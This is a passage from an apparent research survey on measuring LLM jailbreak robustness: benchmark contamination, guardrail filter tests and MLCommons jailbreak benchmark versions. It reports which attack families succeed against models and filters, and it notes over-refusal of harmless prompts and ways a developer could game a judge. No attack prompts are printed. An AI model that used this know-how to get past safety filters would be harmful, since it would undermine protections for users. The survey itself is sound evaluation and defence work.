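|---|---|---|
| Older models as released | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Older models after fine-tuning on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Fine-tuning on published jailbreak prompts cut the older models' attack success rate (ASR) by 27.9 points on HarmBench goals and by a reported 26.1 points on new goals. The newer models' ASR was lower than the unmodified older models' by 40.2 points on HarmBench goals and 36.0 points on new goals. Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure to the prompts helps, but that most of the progress comes from better training data, alignment and testing during development.

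The data behind the 26.1 contain an error. The results for fine-tuned Qwen on the new goals are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench goals. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one column is presumably a copy of the other. If the Qwen column is the copy, the 26.1 is wrong, and if the Mistral column is, the 27.9 and the 32.1% are wrong too. If the Mistral column is genuine, fine-tuning helped Mistral by 35.4 points on HarmBench goals but by only 18.2 on new ones, so about half the benefit depended on knowing the goals. The claim that nearly all of the benefit carried over is therefore unreliable until the team publishes a corrected table.

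The baselines are also inconsistent. Unmodified Qwen has an average ASR of 62.2% on the new goals in one appendix table and 51.8% in another.

### What the usable results show

Because of the copying error, each fine-tuned model has only one usable pair of results, Qwen's on HarmBench goals and Mistral's on new goals. These results show which attacks the fine-tuning helped against, but not how much of the benefit transfers, because the models differ as well as the goals.

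| Kind of attack | Qwen, HarmBench goals | Mistral, new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Template-based | 87.5% → 6% | 62% → 10% |
| Small changes to the text | 20% → 4% | 48% → 2% |
| Persuasion | 75% → 42% | 70% → 32% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 78.5% → 60% | 82% → 70% |
| Optimisation-based | 96% → 72% | 94% → 92% |
| Prompts that another model writes and revises | 51% → 50% | 56% → 52% |
| Average of all 13 | 56.4% → 36.0% | 55.2% → 37.1% |

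The template-based attack almost stopped working, while the attack in which another model writes and revises the prompts worked about as well as before. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have reported either a huge improvement or none, depending on which one it was. Nearly all the new-goal figures are even whole numbers, which suggests that 50 goals were tested. The margin of error on a single figure would then be up to 14 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the two attacks is far larger than that.

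The experiment also doesn't show whether the newer models had learned the attack methods rather than the goals. The new set changed the goals but kept the methods, and Xu and colleagues date 12 of the 13 methods to 2023 or 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so it could have trained the model on examples of all 12. A model trained that way would resist those methods on old and new goals alike, which is the result Xu and colleagues take as evidence against exposure. The experiment included no harmless prompts, so some of the drop in the fine-tuned models may come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

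The choice of models also favoured the conclusion, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini were the two most robust of the newer models. Xu and colleagues also ran the new goals on three other newer models and two other older ones. Across all nine models, the newer group's average lead was about 15 points on HarmBench goals and about 6 on the new goals. The lead shrank by more than half when the goals changed, as one would expect if exposure had played a large part. In the most striking case, two attacks on Qwen2.5-Max, one optimisation-based and one that rewrites the request, never succeeded on HarmBench goals but succeeded on 74% and 66% of the new ones. Training on HarmBench could produce that pattern, but so could a fault in one of the test runs.

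Even the division into old and new models is doubtful. Xu and colleagues say Qwen2.5-7B predates HarmBench, but Alibaba released it in September 2024, the same month as o1-mini, which they count as new. That was about seven months after HarmBench, so Qwen's developers could have used it too. If the older group includes only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B, the two models that Xu and colleagues date to 2023, the newer models lead by about 21 points on HarmBench goals but by about 10 on new ones.

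On the usable results, the fine-tuned models still had ASRs of 36% and 37%, well above the 19.8% and 22.8% of the two strongest newer models on the same goals. Since a single round of fine-tuning on HarmBench was not enough to match the newer models, their lower ASRs were probably due to more than exposure to that one test. The figures do not show whether the remaining difference came from general robustness or from training on the same attack methods.

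### Safety filters and new prompts

Tests of safety filters, or guardrails, give more evidence. A filter is a separate model that checks prompts or replies and blocks those it classes as unsafe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. This was the largest fall in the study, at 57.2 percentage points (which Young sometimes writes as 57.2%), or 63% of the original accuracy. The smallest fall was 6.5 points, for a filter that had classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

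About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that blocks almost nothing would score much lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B is such a filter, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young's totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, depending on how many of the ten harmless new prompts it got right. The mix of prompts therefore explains almost all of its 26-point fall. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, going from about 90% of the public ones to between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

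That still does not show that Qwen3Guard had memorised public prompts. Most public prompts are openly harmful or use well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones look like ordinary business requests. In one of Young's examples, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A filter that had never seen any test prompts could also let that through, and some people would say it should. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed, and that the gap could reflect a change in style rather than contamination. The study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to a different style of attack, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

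Two other studies evaluate their authors' own products. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's filter with one from the company ProtectAI. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. ProtectAI's filter scored 1.000 on 50 prompts that the GuardNet team had generated with a language model, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that ProtectAI's filter had memorised public attacks.

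A simpler explanation is that the 200 prompts contain no hidden instructions for ProtectAI's filter to detect. They are JailbreakBench's plain goals, half harmful and half harmless, with no attack applied. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes the filter as a dedicated prompt-injection detector. Such a detector would not be expected to flag a plain request, however harmful, and this one flagged almost nothing in either half. GuardNet's own score fell from 0.92 on the first set to 0.71 on the second, where a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.67.

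Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, checked for contamination by comparing the benchmarks they used with the 736,803 texts in their filter's training data. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or shared most of its word sequences with one. Four benchmarks had substantial overlap: at least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% of the prompts in a general safety set, 10.0% of a set of jailbreaks and 3.2% of a set of toxic chat messages. When they removed the overlapping prompts and scored the filter again, the largest change was on the jailbreak set, where the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%.

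Repeated prompts had little effect on the scores, but removing them cannot undo what the filter learned about goals and families. On the jailbreak set, the overlap came from public templates, and the filter caught 99.6% of the attacks in the category that used them. On the Russian injection set, it missed only four of 4,417 attacks, and removing the overlapping prompts hardly changed its score. Oblakov and colleagues don't treat that score as independent evidence, because the training data came partly from the same source and included altered versions of some test prompts. The audit could not detect such alterations or translations, and it measured an overlap of just 0.07% for an English version of the same injection set. A low overlap in an audit like this therefore rules out little besides copied prompts.

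### Why developers should train on known attacks anyway

Developers still have reason to train on published attacks, because many attackers copy a jailbreak that works and put their own goal into it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected such jailbreaks from archived pages of a website where users shared them and voted on which ones worked. They added other dated jailbreaks and harmless conversations to build a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

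A detector trained on the first month's data and left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught most of the new jailbreaks because they resembled the old ones. With the detector set to raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The retraining needed no human labels after the first month.

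A developer that ignored this data would leave its users exposed to attacks that anyone can copy. But the study covers the attackers who are easiest to stop. It includes only single prompts that people wrote by hand, and it assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. It also uses votes on the website to estimate how often people used each jailbreak, which may exaggerate how much they reuse popular ones. The retrained detector still missed some unfamiliar attacks. The team caught these with a separate method that tries a suspected jailbreak on other harmful questions. Defences trained on known attacks have done much worse against attackers who study their target.

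Training on a suite therefore improves protection and makes the suite less useful as evidence. Suppose a developer trains on every attack in a public suite and its ASR drops from 40% to 5%. If the attacks are still in circulation, users are safer, and the developer can fairly claim that its model now resists them, but the 35-point drop doesn't show that the model will resist next year's attacks. Readers could more easily tell these claims apart if developers stated which public collections they trained on, as Oblakov and colleagues do.

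### Tests that tell the cases apart

When a developer does not disclose its training data, a tester can still learn much by changing one part of the suite at a time. To find out whether a model has learned the goals, the tester keeps the attack methods and changes the goals, as Xu and colleagues did. The new goals should differ in substance, not just wording. Setting aside a random part of an existing list is not enough, because nearly half of AdvBench's goals have a near-duplicate that may have been in the training data.

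New goals may also be harder or easier to refuse than the old ones, so the test needs a control, ideally a model whose training ended before the old goals were published. If the ASR rises by the same amount for the control and the newer model, the new goals are probably harder to refuse. If it rises only for the newer model, exposure to the old goals is a more likely explanation. The misdated Qwen2.5 matters because a control that may have been trained on the old goals can't reliably separate these two explanations.

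Testing for a family of attack requires the opposite change, which is to pair familiar goals with an unfamiliar kind of attack. Fomin's study of attack detectors shows how much difference holding back a whole source of data can make. The study used 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read each prompt. Usually, a classifier is trained on some prompts from each collection and tested on others from the same collections. Fomin instead left one entire collection out of training, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this for each collection.

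The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. For the classifiers based on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on new collections. Across four models, the usual test overstated AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

One cause was that the classifiers had learned what each collection looked like. A separate classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several collections contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the collection was enough to classify the prompt correctly. This explains only part of the gap, since 12.5 points remained on collections that mixed the two. Two collections may also contain the same kinds of attack, so holding back a collection is not quite the same as holding back a family. A tester who wants to hold back a family has to sort the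 attacks by kind first.

Testers can also check dates. If an attack first appeared after a model's training ended, the model cannot have trained on that exact prompt, but it may still have trained on similar ones. A detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged caught most later jailbreaks because they were variations on earlier ones. Testers should therefore record both when an attack first appeared and what kind of attack it is. They also need to know when training ended, including any later safety updates, and a filter that is retrained every week has no single end date.

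Testers need harmless requests in jailbreak form to find out whether a model has learned only what a jailbreak looks like. WildJailbreak includes such prompts, which use the usual role-play and hypothetical framing. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused them 17.5% of the time. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt and found that the model answered at least once for 91% of the prompts. If every reply had independently had a 17.5% chance of being a refusal, the model would have refused all four times on only about 0.1% of the prompts, rather than 9%. The model therefore refused some harmless prompts consistently. The researchers trained the model on the answers it did give, to teach it to tell harmless requests from harmful ones in the same style.

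Testing with ordinary questions cannot reveal this problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming, but they raised the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound unsafe from 12.2% to 20.6% and 28.3%. Those questions test sensitivity to alarming topics rather than to the form of a jailbreak, so a thorough test would also include harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

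The filter that Oblakov and colleagues built shows how large the effect can be. They set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development began and used them only once, after the filter was final. It caught 91% of the attacks. But the dialogues also contained 71 safe replies to those attacks, many in the voice of a role-play character, and the filter flagged 40 of them (56%). On the two sets of replies that the team had used during development, it had flagged 4% and 19% of the safe ones. The sample is small, but the difference is well outside the margin of error and doesn't show up in the 91% detection rate.

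## What does a benchmark's version number guarantee?

When testers change a benchmark's goals or attacks, they usually give it a new version number. A reader used to software might assume that version 1.0 is the finished form of version 0.5 and that scores from both are on the same scale. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a good case for checking that assumption because it went through three versions in a year and its developers documented many of the changes.

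### Three versions in a year

Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced version 0.5 of their benchmark in *AILuminate Security* (October 2025). They took 1,200 goals from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, and sent them to 39 text models, first as plain requests and then with attacks applied. They called it a draft release, meant to show that the method gave a usable signal, and left high reliability for version 1.0.

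Version 0.7, from February 2026, contains a method and a classification of attacks but no scores. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out both. MLCommons (2026) wrote in its announcement, "This is not a Benchmark release". The team withheld results because it had not yet measured how reliably its judge handled each kind of attack. Without that measurement, nobody could tell whether an unusual score for one kind came from the models or from the judge.

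The classification sorts attacks by how they work into four families, eight categories and 17 types, and each prompt belongs to exactly one type. When a new kind of attack appears, testers are supposed to add a type and leave the old prompts in their existing types, because moving them could change a category's score. Suppose a category holds two attacks with ASRs of 40% and 10%, for an average of 25%. If the next version moved the weaker attack to another category, the first category's ASR would rise to 40%, even though the models and attacks were the same.

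Version 1.0 came out in October 2026, about half a year later than MLCommons had planned. It was the first version to name the models. Goel and colleagues had intended to switch to secret goals, but version 1.0 still draws them from a public set. The version 0.7 paper listed judge reliability for each family of attack among the criteria for the next release, but Maple and colleagues give only overall error rates. The number 1.0 means that the team ran its whole procedure from start to finish for the first time, and it doesn't guarantee anything about older scores.

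| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39 text models, unnamed | 8 text models, named |
| How the team chose them | From a public ranking, skipping any that failed to run | By number of downloads, at most one per developer in each size class |
| Goals | 1,200, covering 12 kinds of harm | 264, covering 11 kinds |
| Attacks | At least 19, using templates or encodings | 12 from eight categories, of which 11 counted |
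| Judge | One model with a custom prompt | Several models working in stages |
| Definition of unsafe | AILuminate standard 1.0 | AILuminate standard 1.4 |
| Grades | Five, relative to a reference model | The same five, with a new rule for choosing the reference |

Both versions test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with single prompts in English. Both compare each model's replies to plain goals with its replies under attack, and both keep the attacks secret.

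Standard 1.4 has a new definition of an unsafe reply, which is easy to overlook. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that fully endorses a crime but gives no useful details counts as a success for the attacker. For privacy and sexual content, only the practical help scale applies.

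### Why the gap fell from 19.8 to 7.57 points

The main measure in both versions is the Resilience Gap, RG:

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

NVR is the non-violating rate, the share of replies that the judge labels safe. In version 0.5, NVR fell from 79.89% without attack to 60.07% under attack, a gap of 19.8 points. In version 1.0, the gap was 7.57 points. Attacks appear to have lost over 60% of their effect in a year.

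Attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 20.11% to 39.93% in version 0.5 and from 11.08% to 18.65% in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as direct evidence of improved safety, because the models, goals, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. The size of the improvement also depends on how the increase is measured. In percentage points, the increase fell by more than half, from 19.82 to 7.57, but the ratio of the rate with attacks to the rate without them fell only from about 2 to about 1.7.

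The results for separate kinds of harm also suggest that the two versions measured different things.

| | Unsafe without attack, 0.5 | Unsafe without attack, 1.0 | Gap, 0.5 | Gap, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 24.82% | 1.56% | 19.33 | 15.11 |
| Hate | 11.10% | 17.71% | 25.71 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 40.72% | 20.31% | 6.41 | −2.64 |
| All kinds | 20.11% | 11.08% | 19.81 | 7.57 |

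In version 0.5, violent crime had the third-highest rate of unsafe replies to plain goals, and hate had the lowest. In version 1.0, violent crime had the lowest rate and hate was tied for second-highest. The rate for hate rose by more than half, while the rate for violent crime fell by 94%. New goals and a new definition of unsafe could explain both changes. Better safety training might have lowered all the rates, some more than others, but it would not easily explain the increase for hate.

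The way the team chose its goals may have contributed. For version 1.0 it tried about 12,000 goals on 12 models and kept only those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models. It then favoured those that most models had handled safely, and two people picked 24 for each kind of harm. The rate without attack therefore depends on this filter as well as the models. The samples are also small. The 1.56% for violent crime is three unsafe replies out of 192.

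Version 1.0 left out specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, because a model can satisfy the standard there just by adding a disclaimer. This change had almost no effect on the gap, which would still have been 19.8 points in version 0.5 without that category.

The choice of models had a much larger effect. Three of the eight models in version 1.0 have 31 billion parameters or fewer, and their average gap was about 21 points, close to the overall result of version 0.5. Because the eight models count equally, their gaps add up to 8 × 7.57, or about 61 points. The gaps of the three small models add up to about 63 points, so the five large models average slightly below zero.

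The overall gap thus depends heavily on how many small models are in the panel. MLCommons had aimed for five of each size before two models dropped out. With the same averages, a panel of five small and five large models would have had a gap of about 10 points.

Comparing the 21 points with the earlier 19.8 doesn't show that small models have made no progress. The comparison has all the same problems, and three models are also a tiny sample. Nobody outside MLCommons knows how many of the 39 earlier models were small. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also one of the models the team tuned its attacks on, so its gap may be too large.

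The mix of attacks matters about as much. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and the weakest category did so 12.0% of the time. The rate without attack was 11.08%, so a suite of only role-play and template attacks would have given a gap of 24.6 points, and one of only the weakest category a gap of 0.9. Changing only the mix, with the same models and judge, could therefore shift the gap by more than the difference between the two versions.

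Goel and colleagues had already concluded from version 0.5 that results would "depend critically on the choice of tactics". Two of their attacks had a large effect on the score, and the weakest had almost none. Every attack counts equally in the average, so adding weak attacks makes the models look safer.

### Models that did better under attack

None of the 39 text models in version 0.5 scored better under attack than without it. In version 1.0, three of the eight did: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, all from the large group. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say their results don't show which is correct.

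The models may be robust and recognise a harmful request in any disguise. That would explain a gap near zero, but a negative gap needs a further explanation, such as a model that refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model may also fail to understand a disguised request, such as one in code, and give a harmless reply. Or it may understand the request and answer in the same code, and the judge may mark the reply as safe because it can't decode it.

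Failure to understand seems the least likely of these for the three models, since large models are generally better at decoding than small ones. This ability may also make the judge's task harder, because a model that can read a code can often write in it.

If a model fails to understand the prompts, a more capable successor may understand them and comply, which would widen the gap even if its safety training were just as good.

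Testing the model on harmless requests in the same disguises would separate most of these cases. If the model answers correctly, it can read the disguise and isn't refusing it on sight. A refusal would suggest that the model is reacting to how the prompt looks, and a confused answer would suggest that it doesn't understand the prompt. To check the judge, people would have to decode and label a sample of replies. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals triggered by a prompt's form separately from those triggered by its goal.

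Some of the smaller gaps may also be noise. Each model's score without attack comes from 264 replies. For a model with an average rate of unsafe replies, that score alone has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, so its true gap may be zero.

### How the same model can earn four different grades

MLCommons bases its grades on the ratio of two rates of unsafe replies:

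S* = S / S_ref

Here S is the rate for the model being graded, and S_ref is the rate for the reference model. A model earns "Very Good" if S* is at most 0.5, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" if it is at least 1.5 but below 3, and "Poor" if it is 3 or more. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 15% of the time and never changes. Its grade then depends entirely on the reference.

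| Reference model's rate | S* | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| 20% | 0.75 | Good |
| 10% | 1.5 | Fair |
| 5% | 3 | Poor |

If the reference model's rate falls from 20% to 10% between two versions, the model being graded drops from "Good" to "Fair" without becoming less safe. If both models' rates halve, the grade stays the same even though the graded model has improved.

This is partly deliberate. Goel and colleagues intended "Good" to mean competitive with the state of the art, which is useful to someone choosing between models today. But such a grade measures progress poorly because the standard moves with the field.

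MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for the first version, puts the grade boundaries at unsafe rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. With these boundaries, the average model's unsafe rate would be graded "Good" without attack (20.11%) and "Fair" under attack (39.93%). This fits the published results, in which 29 of the 39 models dropped by one grade under attack and six dropped by two. However, the bands are wide enough that a model's unsafe rate could double from 23.1% to 46.2% and its grade would still be "Fair".

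Version 1.0 chooses the reference model differently, using the small model that performs second-best when not under attack. The panel has only three small models, so this is the middle one. If a better small model had joined the panel, another model would have become the reference, and some of the other grades could have changed. Comparing grades across versions therefore requires the underlying rates, including the reference model's in each version.

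### Four ways to revise a suite

Testers who want to keep a benchmark going have four main options.

| | What stays comparable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the suite | All scores, unless developers train on it | The attacks become outdated |
| Add new attacks to the old ones | Scores on the old part | The combined score changes its meaning |
| Replace the suite | Nothing, unless old models take the new test | Testers must rerun old models |
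| Keep a frozen core beside a changing part | Scores on the core | The core still becomes outdated |

Freezing the attack suite keeps scores the most comparable and takes the least work, but the earlier evidence on patches and training shows that a frozen suite can quickly lose its value. It still works well for checking whether a new model has become vulnerable again to old attacks.

Adding attacks to a benchmark works only if testers report results for the old and new attacks separately. Suppose a model has an ASR of 10% on ten old attacks, and testers add five newer ones that succeed 40% of the time. The combined ASR is 20%, so the model appears to have become twice as vulnerable. Readers with the separate figures can see that the model hasn't changed. Each new version also takes more resources to run, and the old attacks still count toward the average long after attackers have stopped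 using them.

Replacing a benchmark keeps the test relevant and is sometimes the only sensible choice, as it was for the injection benchmark that Anthropic retired. Anthropic linked the old and new tests by running an older model on the new one. But a model with scores only on the old test can't be placed on the new scale unless someone runs it on the new test or uses the statistical methods that a later section covers.

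A benchmark with a frozen core and a changing part combines the advantages of the other methods, and it also helps testers check whether an improvement is general. Suppose they run an old model and its successor on both parts. If the successor's attack success rate (ASR) is 20 points lower on the core but no lower on the newer attacks, its developer may have trained on the core or on similar attacks. If the ASR falls by a similar amount on both parts, the improvement is probably more general. This method also requires some reruns, because testers have to run the old model on each new changing part.

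Of the four, this is the best choice for a benchmark meant to show trends. MLCommons has so far mostly chosen replacement. Its attack categories are stable and should change only through additions, so readers can compare categories that have the same definition. But attacks within a category can differ greatly in strength. When a prompt in version 1.0 was faulty, the team replaced it with one from a different attack in the same category, which keeps the category covered but can change the score.

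The move from version 1.0 to 1.1 will probably break comparability again, although it sounds smaller than the move from 0.5 to 1.0. Maple and colleagues plan to change the source of the goals, the design of the judge, the range of attacks and how they select models. If they make all these changes at once, a change in the gap will again have no clear cause.

MLCommons could avoid this by running the eight models from version 1.0 on version 1.1. This should be possible because the models' weights are public and stay available when a hosting company changes its catalogue. MLCommons could do the same for version 0.5 if it kept the attacks and a list of the models, but outsiders cannot because they have neither.

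### What a later tester needs to know

A rerun is only as good as the record of the original test. Goel and colleagues list the documents that an auditor should receive, and Maple and colleagues describe what they store for version 1.0. Together with the problems above, these suggest that the record for each version should contain the following:

- **Goals:** the exact text, the source and the selection rule, including which models the testers used to filter them.
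- **Attacks:** the finished prompts, the code and settings that produced them, the category of each attack, and the reason for any exclusion.
- **Models:** the exact model files, any compression, the system message, the sampling settings, the software versions and the date of the test.
- **Judge:** the models it uses, their prompts, the thresholds, the rule for combining verdicts, and the human labels used to check it.
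- **Scoring:** the weight of each attack and kind of harm, the identity of the reference model, and its unsafe rate before any conversion into grades.
- **Changes:** what differs from the previous version, and which models have taken both.

Goel and colleagues also recommend storing hashes of the prompts and replies. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If testers publish the hashes of a secret suite, they can later prove to an auditor that a rerun used the same prompts, without showing the prompts to developers.

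A model's name is not enough to identify it. MLCommons prohibited testing any model that had helped create the attacks, but Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the prompts for one attack in version 1.0 and was also in the panel. The hosting service offered a compressed copy under a slightly different name, and the team noticed the overlap only after running the tests. For version 1.1, the team plans to compare the underlying model files instead of the names.

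## Do secret attack sets keep scores meaningful, and for how long?

Even an exact rerun of an old test means little if developers have trained on the test since, so some testers keep part of it secret. This works for a while because developers can't train on prompts they have never seen. But testers have to send the secret prompts to a model to use them, and every published score reveals a little about those prompts.

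### What a tester can withhold

Testers can hide the goals, the attack methods, the finished prompts and the judge. Hiding each one guards against a different kind of overfitting, where a model scores better on the test without improving in general.

| Withheld | What this prevents | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Training a model to refuse those requests in any disguise | A way to check that the requests are harmful and varied |
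| Attack methods | Training on the families of attack in the suite | A way to tell how strong the attacks are |
| Finished prompts | Memorising the exact text | A way to rerun the test |
| Judge | Tuning replies to the judge's blind spots, or using it as a filter | A way to check its verdicts |

Releasing the judge could quickly ruin a benchmark. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* that a developer with the judge could run every reply through it and block any it flagged. The model would get a perfect score, but harmful replies that the judge missed would still reach users. If the judge raised many false alarms, many harmless replies would also be blocked.

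The jailbreak benchmark builds on AILuminate, a safety benchmark for which MLCommons keeps the judge and half of the prompts secret. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, which MLCommons drew at random from the same pool. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest. Only the official set, which is the secret half, counts towards a grade.

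Because the split is random, the two sets should be about equally difficult. If a model gives unsafe replies about 10% of the time, chance alone would rarely make its rates on the two sets differ by more than 0.8 percentage points. A model that does clearly better on the practice set has probably learned something specific to that set.

For version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues divide the material as follows.

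| | Public | Open only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories and how the team chose from them | The attacks themselves, their code and settings, and the finished prompts |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models in it, their instructions, the thresholds and the rule for combining verdicts |
| Results | Each system's grade and Resilience Gap, and averages by kind of harm and by attack category | Each system's results by kind of harm and attack category, with all prompts, replies and human labels |

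MLCommons withholds the detailed results for each system partly because it can't yet attach reliable margins of error to them. It expects to publish most of them once it can.

The goals are the weak point because they come from AILuminate's practice set, which developers may already have trained on. MLCommons plans to take the goals for version 1.1 from the official set instead. That would close this gap, but the jailbreak benchmark also sends each goal to the models without a disguise, so every run would expose part of AILuminate's official set as well.

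### How the prompts get out

Running a secret attack set is the most direct way to leak it. When the developer hosts the model, the tester has to send every finished prompt to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts or train on them, but the tester has little means of checking. A developer that collects suspicious conversations to train its next safety filter may also collect the test prompts without intending to cheat.

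Maple and colleagues left closed models out of version 1.0 partly because open weights let MLCommons control who keeps the data, so version 1.0 doesn't cover closed products such as ChatGPT. This protection is temporary, because MLCommons intends to add closed systems in later versions. For AILuminate, it had already tested some systems through their providers' interfaces, so it no longer controls who keeps those prompts.

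People can leak prompts too. Three outside suppliers wrote most of AILuminate's prompts, and 15 volunteers each checked a few dozen of them for realism. The suppliers' contracts forbid them to license the same prompts to anyone else. But Ghosh and colleagues report that, for version 1.0, MLCommons had not searched the internet for leaked prompts or planted canaries, which are distinctive pieces of text that let a tester check later whether a model trained on the set. It relied instead on adding new prompts from time to time and comparing scores on the old and new ones.

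An attack set can also become outdated without a leak, because other people may discover and publish the same attacks. The MLCommons team took all the methods in its jailbreak benchmark from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and hides only which ones it chose and how it applied them. A developer that trains against every well-known family of attack will cover much of the benchmark without seeing any of it.

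### What a hundred scores reveal

Even if no prompt leaks, developers can learn about a secret set from the scores. How much this matters depends on whether they use earlier scores to decide what to submit next.

In the harmless case, a tester scores k models that were all fixed before anyone saw a result. Suppose the set contains n prompts, drawn independently from a large population of attacks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that one model's measured ASR is more than ε away from its true rate is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use this bound as their starting point:

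P(at least one error above ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 1,200 prompts, 100 models and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(8.29/2,400), or 0.059, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores are within about six percentage points of their true rates. The table gives the bound, in percentage points, for other cases.

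| Prompts | 1 score | 100 scores | 10,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| 1,200 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Reusing the set raises the error bound only slightly, because k, the number of scores, appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,200 prompts, going from 100 scores to 10,000 adds 1.4 points. Using a larger set lowers the bound much more than limiting reuse does.

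The bound covers sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. It also holds only if the prompts are independent, and jailbreak prompts that share a goal are not. A suite that turns 264 goals into several thousand prompts therefore gives a less precise score than the same number of independent prompts would, and in the worst case the score is no more precise than one from 264 prompts.

### When the next model depends on the last score

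This reassuring result fails once developers use earlier scores to choose their next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a test set gives a valid estimate only for a model chosen independently of it. If a developer kept a change because it lowered the score on the secret set, the new model reflects something about that set, so the set is no longer fresh data.

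Blum and Hardt show how large the error can become, using the example of a machine-learning contest in which entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels and learn what share they got right. One entrant submits many random lists of guesses, and about half score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant keeps those and takes their majority vote on each label, which combines their small advantages into a larger one. This method is useless for predicting new data, but the final list scores above 50% on the hidden labels by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of lists submitted and n is the number of hidden labels.

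With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 labels, the final score is about 61% by a rough calculation, so 11 points of it are spurious. If someone had fixed 1,001 lists in advance, the earlier bound would have limited the error to 3.6 points.

An AI developer submits a model rather than a list of answers, so it could not easily copy this trick. But a milder version can happen without bad intent. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to its safety training and keeps each one that lowers the ASR on the secret set. Some of those changes will have made the model more robust, others will have helped only on these prompts, and the developer can't tell from the score which are which.

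The damage from reuse is sometimes small. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries from a contest on predicting photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest that reuse does less harm when entrants check only whether a new entry scores well above their previous best.

The Ladder, a scoring method for leaderboards, releases a new score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This stops entrants from accumulating small gains from luck. With k entries and n test items, the worst-case error is on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of entries. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A developer that submits models under several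 names could weaken the protection in the same way.

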